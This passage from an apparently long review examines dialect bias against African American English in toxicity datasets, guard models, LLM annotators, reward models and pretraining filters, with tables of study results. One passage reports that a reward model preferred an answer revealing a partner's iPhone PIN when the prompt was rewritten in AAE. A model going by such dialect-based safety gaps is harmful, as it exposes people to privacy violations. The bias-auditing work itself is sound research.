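Some researchers have returned to human annotators but chosen or instructed them differently. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) chose annotators by whether they belonged to the group a post was about. They collected 40,000 labels on 6,822 posts about eight groups, including 788 posts about Black people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of the posts, and outsiders more often called a post toxic. Posts about Black people had one of the highest rates of disagreement.

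The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, on different sets of labels. They tested each version on 669 posts, treating the group members' labels as correct.

| Labels used for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders | 72.3% |
| Majority of both | 74.9% |
| Group members | 75.2% |

Most of the gain came from fine-tuning on these posts, regardless of who labelled them. Using group members' labels instead of outsiders' added 2.9 points, or about 19 posts, and the results with group members' labels and with pooled labels differed by two posts. On posts about Black people, accuracy rose from 59.2 to 71.8 percent, but that is probably a difference of only nine posts out of 71. OpenAI's o4-mini did slightly better on these posts without fine-tuning, at 74.6 percent.

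Suvarna and colleagues' study is good evidence that the choice of annotators changes what a model learns. It doesn't show how many fewer AAE posts such a model would flag, because it wasn't designed to study dialect. The original posts are machine-written statements about groups, and the annotators were Black people who may or may not speak AAE.

Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, changed the instructions given to annotators but chose the annotators in a conventional way. Under Hou's criteria, a text is toxic only if it is both aggressive and directed at other people. Two annotators who applied these criteria to 400 tweets from the Davidson dataset agreed on 92.5 percent of them, while two who were asked only whether each tweet was toxic or offensive agreed on 76.5 percent. In one AAE tweet from the dataset, the writer uses "b\*tch" and "n\*gga" in a joke about a woman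 who is obsessed with her boyfriend, then says she is obsessed with her own. Under Hou's criteria, the tweet is mildly aggressive but not toxic, because it attacks nobody.

Agreement doesn't make the labels accurate, though. The criteria list "n\*gga" as an aggressive word in every context. A greeting such as "Wussup, n\*gga!" contains the word and addresses someone, so its label still depends on whether the annotator takes it as an attack. It is also unclear how many of the original labels the criteria would change, because Hou's figures conflict. Hou reports that the new labels match the old ones on 75 to 77 percent of tweets, but also reports a chance-corrected score, Gwet's AC1, below zero. That much agreement would give a score of at least 0.5.

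A cheaper approach is to have a language model imitate annotators. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) reports that models told to answer as a Black person rated some AAE posts as less toxic than models told to answer as a conservative. The posts with the largest differences all used the n-word in its reclaimed sense. But the average shifts were small and did not appear in every setting, and a model's imitation of Black annotators is a weak basis for correcting a dataset that left out their opinions.

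### Which remedy reaches which fault

In these datasets, some harmless AAE tweets have the wrong label, and everyday AAE is largely missing. Few of the remedies address both problems.

| Remedy | Wrong labels | Missing everyday AAE |
|---|---|---|
| LMixin | Remain, but those that fit the pattern count for less | Not added; existing exceptions count for more |
| AFLite and data maps | Some removed, if the mistakes follow a pattern | Not added |
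| Relabelling by translation | Some corrected | Not added |
| Balancing by removing tweets | Remain | Not added |
| Machine-written AAE | Remain in the old tweets | Added, in an imitation of the dialect |
| New labels from informed annotators | Corrected, as far as the annotators agree | Added only if they also label new tweets |

Relabelling helps more than the table shows, because each corrected tweet also becomes a harmless AAE example. In the Founta dataset, relabelling changed 11.5 percent of the toxic labels on AAE tweets. The same rate in the Davidson dataset would raise the number of harmless AAE tweets from about 100 to about 650. All of them would still contain a Hatebase term, so researchers would also need new tweets drawn at random.

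Garg and colleagues describe experiments in which the source of the text affected the quality of a toxicity dataset more than the sampling method did. Adding posts from a site where AAE speakers talk mostly to one another may therefore improve a dataset more than adding tweets chosen with better keywords.

The cost of annotation need not be a large obstacle. Suvarna and colleagues paid their 828 annotators at least $16 an hour for sessions of 25 to 28 minutes. If each person took part once, the 40,000 labels cost about $6,000 in wages, or 15 cents each. At that rate, five labels on each of 5,000 randomly chosen AAE tweets would cost about $3,750, not counting recruitment platform fees or the extra work of finding annotators who know the dialect.

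## Dialect bias in large language models that judge text

Classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets needed thousands of labelled tweets. A large language model can judge a post from a written instruction in its prompt, without any labelled tweets. Developers now use these models to moderate posts, label training data and score other models' answers, work that small classifiers or crowdworkers used to do.

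### How bias enters each job

A platform can moderate posts by putting its rules in a general model's prompt or by using a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to flag harmful text. *TWGuard* (2026) lists commercial services such as OpenAI Moderation and guard models such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), LlamaGuard 3 is based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, ShieldGemma on Google's Gemma 2 and WildGuard on Mistral 7B. Guard models inherit what the original model learned about AAE from web text, then learn more from the labels in their safety training. The written rules can also add bias. For example, ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy names racial slurs, so the model has to classify a friendly "n\*gga" as a slur or not.

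When a language model labels training data, any bias it has about AAE enters the labels, and a smaller classifier fine-tuned on them learns the same bias. A majority vote among crowdworkers cancels some errors because people make partly different mistakes. Labeling the same text several times with one model is no substitute, since the model can repeat the same mistake each time. Chance and Chang (2026) put the same questions to several models three times in *Policy Over Purpose*, and three of the models gave practically identical reasons on every run.

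A reward model scores possible answers to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, then use its scores to train a chatbot. If those people disliked African American English (AAE), or the pairs contain hardly any of it, the scores for AAE will be biased or unreliable. The chatbot still learns from these scores, and someone may later use it to moderate posts or label data.

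### Toxicity ratings in two dialects

In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) asked four models to classify 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful. They then either named the speaker's ethnicity ("The African-American person said...") or had Llama 3 8B rewrite the sentence in a dialect associated with that ethnicity. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed.

| Model | African American speaker named | British speaker named | Rewritten in AAE | Rewritten in British English |
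|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.7% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.3% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

Three of the four models changed their classifications more often for British English than for AAE, so the totals alone aren't evidence of bias against AAE. The direction of the changes is more worrying, because Malik and colleagues report that sentences first classified as harmless were more likely to be reclassified as hateful with African American or Jamaican markers than with the other dialects' markers.

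Some of the changes in verdict probably come from bad rewriting. In one example, the British English version of a sentence about shooting children called for "a good ol' fashioned British bashing", and the verdict changed from hateful to not hateful. The researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and thought they kept the original meaning, but this example suggests that some didn't.

Machine-written AAE can differ from the way people speak it. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compared interviews with AAE speakers to imitations by three models. Per 10,000 sentences, the speakers used habitual *be* about 30 times, Gemma 2 used it 5 times and GPT-4o-mini 11 times. The speakers used "ain't" 85 times, Gemma 254 times and GPT-4o-mini less than once. A test built on generated text may therefore measure a model's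 reaction to an inaccurate imitation of the dialect.

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three small models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 language varieties, including ten rule-generated varieties of English. They defined a model's consistency as

1 − average of |accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on the dialect|

For English, the models' consistency scores were between 96 and 98 percent. But this measure can hide the error that matters most for AAE, which is flagging harmless statements as toxic. Suppose a model judges 100 harmless and 100 toxic statements in each dialect. In SAE it flags 5 harmless statements and misses 10 toxic ones, and in AAE it flags 10 harmless statements and misses 5 toxic ones. Its accuracy is the same in both dialects, so its consistency is 100 percent, although it wrongly flags twice as many statements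 in AAE. The scores are also averages across the ten English varieties.

More recent evidence points to a bias against AAE. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of the 19 models rated AAE texts as more toxic than SAE texts with the same content. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, the probability of at least 18 rating AAE as more toxic would be about 1 in 26,000. The true probability is much higher, because the models share training data and all rated the same 20 pairs. The direction of the bias is still hard to dismiss, but 20 pairs are too few to establish how much more AAE a platform would remove.

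The evidence on guard models is less direct. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tests five open systems, including two current guard models, in eleven languages to see whether they can rank harmful messages above harmless ones with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did this worse than individual native speakers. This suggests that guard models still rely heavily on surface wording, but the test did not cover AAE. Kim and colleagues did compare the dialects, but the filter they tested was a fine-tuned DistilBERT, which is much smaller than these guard models.

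### Reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tested guard models on the words that cause AAE speakers the most trouble. They used the 300 texts that Chance and colleagues had collected for their study of reclaimed slurs, 100 of which contain the n-word. They tested four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama). Each had to classify the slur as reclaimed or derogatory. Where a system could only flag a text, the researchers counted a flag as "derogatory". They compared the results with the majority view of annotators from each community, using Cohen's kappa:

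κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

About 59 percent of the texts count as reclaimed. A system that labeled every text derogatory would agree with the annotators on the other 41 percent, which is the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa would be 0.

Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system and highest for Llama 3, at 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. Its overall accuracy was 37 percent, which implies that it also failed to flag about a tenth of the derogatory texts.

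These poor results partly reflect problems with the labels used to score the models. The Black annotators agreed no better than chance on whether the n-word was reclaimed in a given text, so even an excellent model might score near zero against their majority vote. The annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not tell the models this. A model would therefore be marked wrong if it called a text derogatory because someone outside the group might have written it.

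WildGuard's score is also weak evidence about dialect, because its developers built it to detect harmful requests to chatbots and the texts were ordinary posts. Omni-Moderation's results are hard to interpret because the paper describes it as a service that returns scores, but also reports that it produced labels and written reasons in response to prompts.

Chance and Chang compared how moderation systems and general models handle reclaimed slurs and found no consistent difference. One of their comparisons is doubtful because they treat WildLlama as WildGuard's base model, while *ExpGuard* lists Mistral 7B. The general models in their audit date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

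### Perceived anger

Emotion recognition is a useful comparison because a model prompted to moderate posts must often judge whether they are hostile. Dorn and colleagues tested language models on their Los Angeles tweets, in addition to SpanEmo, the BERT-based classifier described earlier. GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in AAE-heavy tweets as in the others, a higher ratio than SpanEmo's, but it made far fewer such errors. Its overall false positive rate was 12 percent, so its rates were probably about 20 percent for AAE-heavy tweets and 7 percent for the others, a gap of 13 points compared with SpanEmo's 35.

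GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in the AAE-heavy tweets. A model that mislabels banter as anger could easily mislabel it as abuse too, though Dorn and colleagues did not ask for toxicity ratings.

In their results, the better models agreed more with annotators who did not speak AAE than with those who did on anger, joy and disgust, but not on love. Someone who used GPT-4o-mini to relabel a dataset would therefore tend to get outsiders' readings again, though at lower cost. The bias can also affect research. Across Los Angeles, predictions of anger were more common in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27), which a careless analyst could mistake for a finding about the residents.

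### Covert prejudice

*AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of language models and AAE, tested how models judge people who write in the dialect. The researchers gave models texts in AAE and SAE and asked what the author was like, without mentioning race. The models associated AAE with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they were also more likely to convict AAE speakers and to sentence them to death. When asked directly about African Americans, the models gave much more favourable answers. Training on human feedback had reduced the open prejudice but left the reaction to dialect largely unchanged.

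The models in that study, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, but later ones still react to dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias grows when a model judges the two versions together.

The difference between the two kinds of question is worrying for moderation, because a developer who asks a model whether Black people are hostile will get a reassuring answer but learn nothing about how the model treats dialect words such as "finna". The bias shows up only in tests that vary the dialect itself.

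### Reward models

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models. Some had been trained to produce scores directly. Others were chatbots trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. For a chatbot of this kind, the score of an answer y to a prompt x is

log( π(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) )

where π is the probability that the trained chatbot gives to the answer and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability before this training. If training doubled an answer's probability, its score is log 2, or 0.69.

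The researchers took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and converted the prompts and answers into AAE with ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules. All 17 models then picked the better answer less often. The rate fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. One model picked a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but picked an answer that gave the PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?".

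All 17 models also gave higher scores to the SAE versions, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, and scored SAE answers above AAE ones even when the prompt was in AAE. But AAE speakers had rated text produced by the pronunciation rules at only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model that penalizes clumsy writing would give that text lower scores even if it had no bias against AAE.

The preference for SAE largely disappeared when the AAE was written by people. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 texts, mostly tweets, along with SAE versions that people had written. Six models scored SAE significantly higher, nine scored AAE significantly higher, and two showed no clear difference. The largest difference, 0.65 standard deviations, favoured AAE. This test is limited too, because the models scored each text as an answer to an empty prompt, which is very unlike their normal use. The drop in accuracy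 therefore seems fairly well supported for AAE generated by rules, but the evidence that reward models score real AAE lower than SAE is weak.

It is also unclear which dialect a reward model should prefer in replies to AAE speakers. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used SAE. Replies in SAE may suit many AAE speakers, as long as the model understands the question. None of these tests had a reward model compare two verdicts on the same AAE post, which would show whether training on the scores leads chatbots to over-flag the dialect.

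### Prompts, corrected labels and written policies

Crowdworkers judged tweets more leniently when Sap and colleagues told them the tweets were in AAE. The same information is easy to add to a prompt, but it may not have the same effect on a model. When Malik and colleagues' prompt said the speaker was African American, Llama 3 8B changed 24 percent of its verdicts, and it was more likely to switch from harmless to hateful than when the prompt named most other groups. Larger models' verdicts barely changed. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, though, because the prompt named an ethnicity without explaining anything about the dialect.

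Chance and Chang used a longer prompt with definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group. It brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators but made Llama 3 and WildLlama worse. The models' stated reasons changed more reliably than their answers. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most distinctive word in their explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*. Because the prompt added the definitions and the author's identity together, it is unclear which of the two helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2.

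Dorn and colleagues gave models three labelled tweets as examples, in some cases with explanations by AAE speakers of tweets that outsiders had misunderstood. This barely changed overall F1. The explanations were meant to reduce how often models wrongly detected anger in AAE tweets, but Dorn and colleagues don't report whether they did.

None of these studies directly repeated the human experiment by giving a current model the same AAE tweets with and without a statement of the dialect and counting the toxic labels. This test would be cheap because it needs no new annotators.

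Fine-tuning on better labels carries over to large models more easily, because they learn from labels just as BERT does. Suvarna and colleagues found a small gain from using group members' labels, although they did not measure flag rates for AAE. Fine-tuning on more varied text without correcting labels has also helped only slightly. Dorn and colleagues tested Latimer, a GPT model further trained on oral histories, folk tales and community publications. It wrongly detected anger 2.6 times as often in AAE-heavy tweets as in other tweets, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini.

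A written policy has an advantage over learned labels because a platform can change it in a minute. Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the 0.74 that a program would score on these texts by calling every slur reclaimed. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model became more lenient towards both and only slightly better at telling them apart.

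A platform may still prefer that leniency if wrongly removed posts are its main problem, but more abuse will get through. A policy also can't supply the speaker's identity. Chance and Chang suggest sending cases that depend on it to human moderators.

### Filters on pretraining text

Bias can also pass from older tools to newer models through the text developers leave out of pretraining. The simplest filter is a blocklist, which deletes every page that contains a listed word. Google used one to build C4, a collection of web pages for training language models. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex" and "n\*gga".

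The researchers compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist, using the Blodgett dialect model to sort the pages. The blocklist removed 42 percent of AAE pages and 32 percent of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of pages in white-aligned English. Only 0.07 percent of the remaining pages were in AAE. The list was supposed to catch sexual material, but in a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only about 31 percent belonged to groups of pages with mainly sexual content. Other groups dealt with medicine, law and politics.

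In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later counted 447,032 AAE pages without the blocklist and 280,604 with it. The blocklist thus removed 37 percent of AAE pages, compared with about 8 percent of all pages. However, a check by AAE speakers who read some of the pages casts doubt on all these counts. Even among pages with a dialect score of 0.9 or higher, only 23 percent contained recognisable features of AAE. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The dialect model was trained on tweets and evidently does much worse on web pages.

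The blocklist does seem to have made real AAE rarer, however. According to a separate program that detects grammar instead of vocabulary, every AAE feature it checked for, including the missing *to be*, was less common after filtering. But some of the removed text was not worth keeping. The AAE speakers judged the unfiltered pages inappropriate or stereotypical more often than the filtered ones, and lyrics and advertisements that imitate AAE are poor examples of how people talk.

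Newer filters use trained models to score each page and can reproduce the bias in their training data. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages in both dialects, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE. A hate-speech classifier used as a filter would remove some harmless AAE for the same reasons it flags harmless tweets. The next model would then have fewer friendly uses of words such as "finna" to learn from during pretraining.

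Trying to stop a pretrained model from writing toxic text can cause similar damage. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that several methods for doing this worsened models' predictions of AAE more than their predictions of white-aligned English. The models also wrote worse continuations of AAE prompts. The methods treated the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity and steered the models away from it.

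Removing toxic text from training data can also make a model worse at moderation. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of two large collections, one of them C4. Filtering out toxic pages made the models less likely to write toxic text but also less able to recognise it. The results were not separated by dialect. Deas and colleagues measured what the filters remove but did not train models on the filtered text, so their figures can't show how many more AAE posts a model flags because of the missing text.
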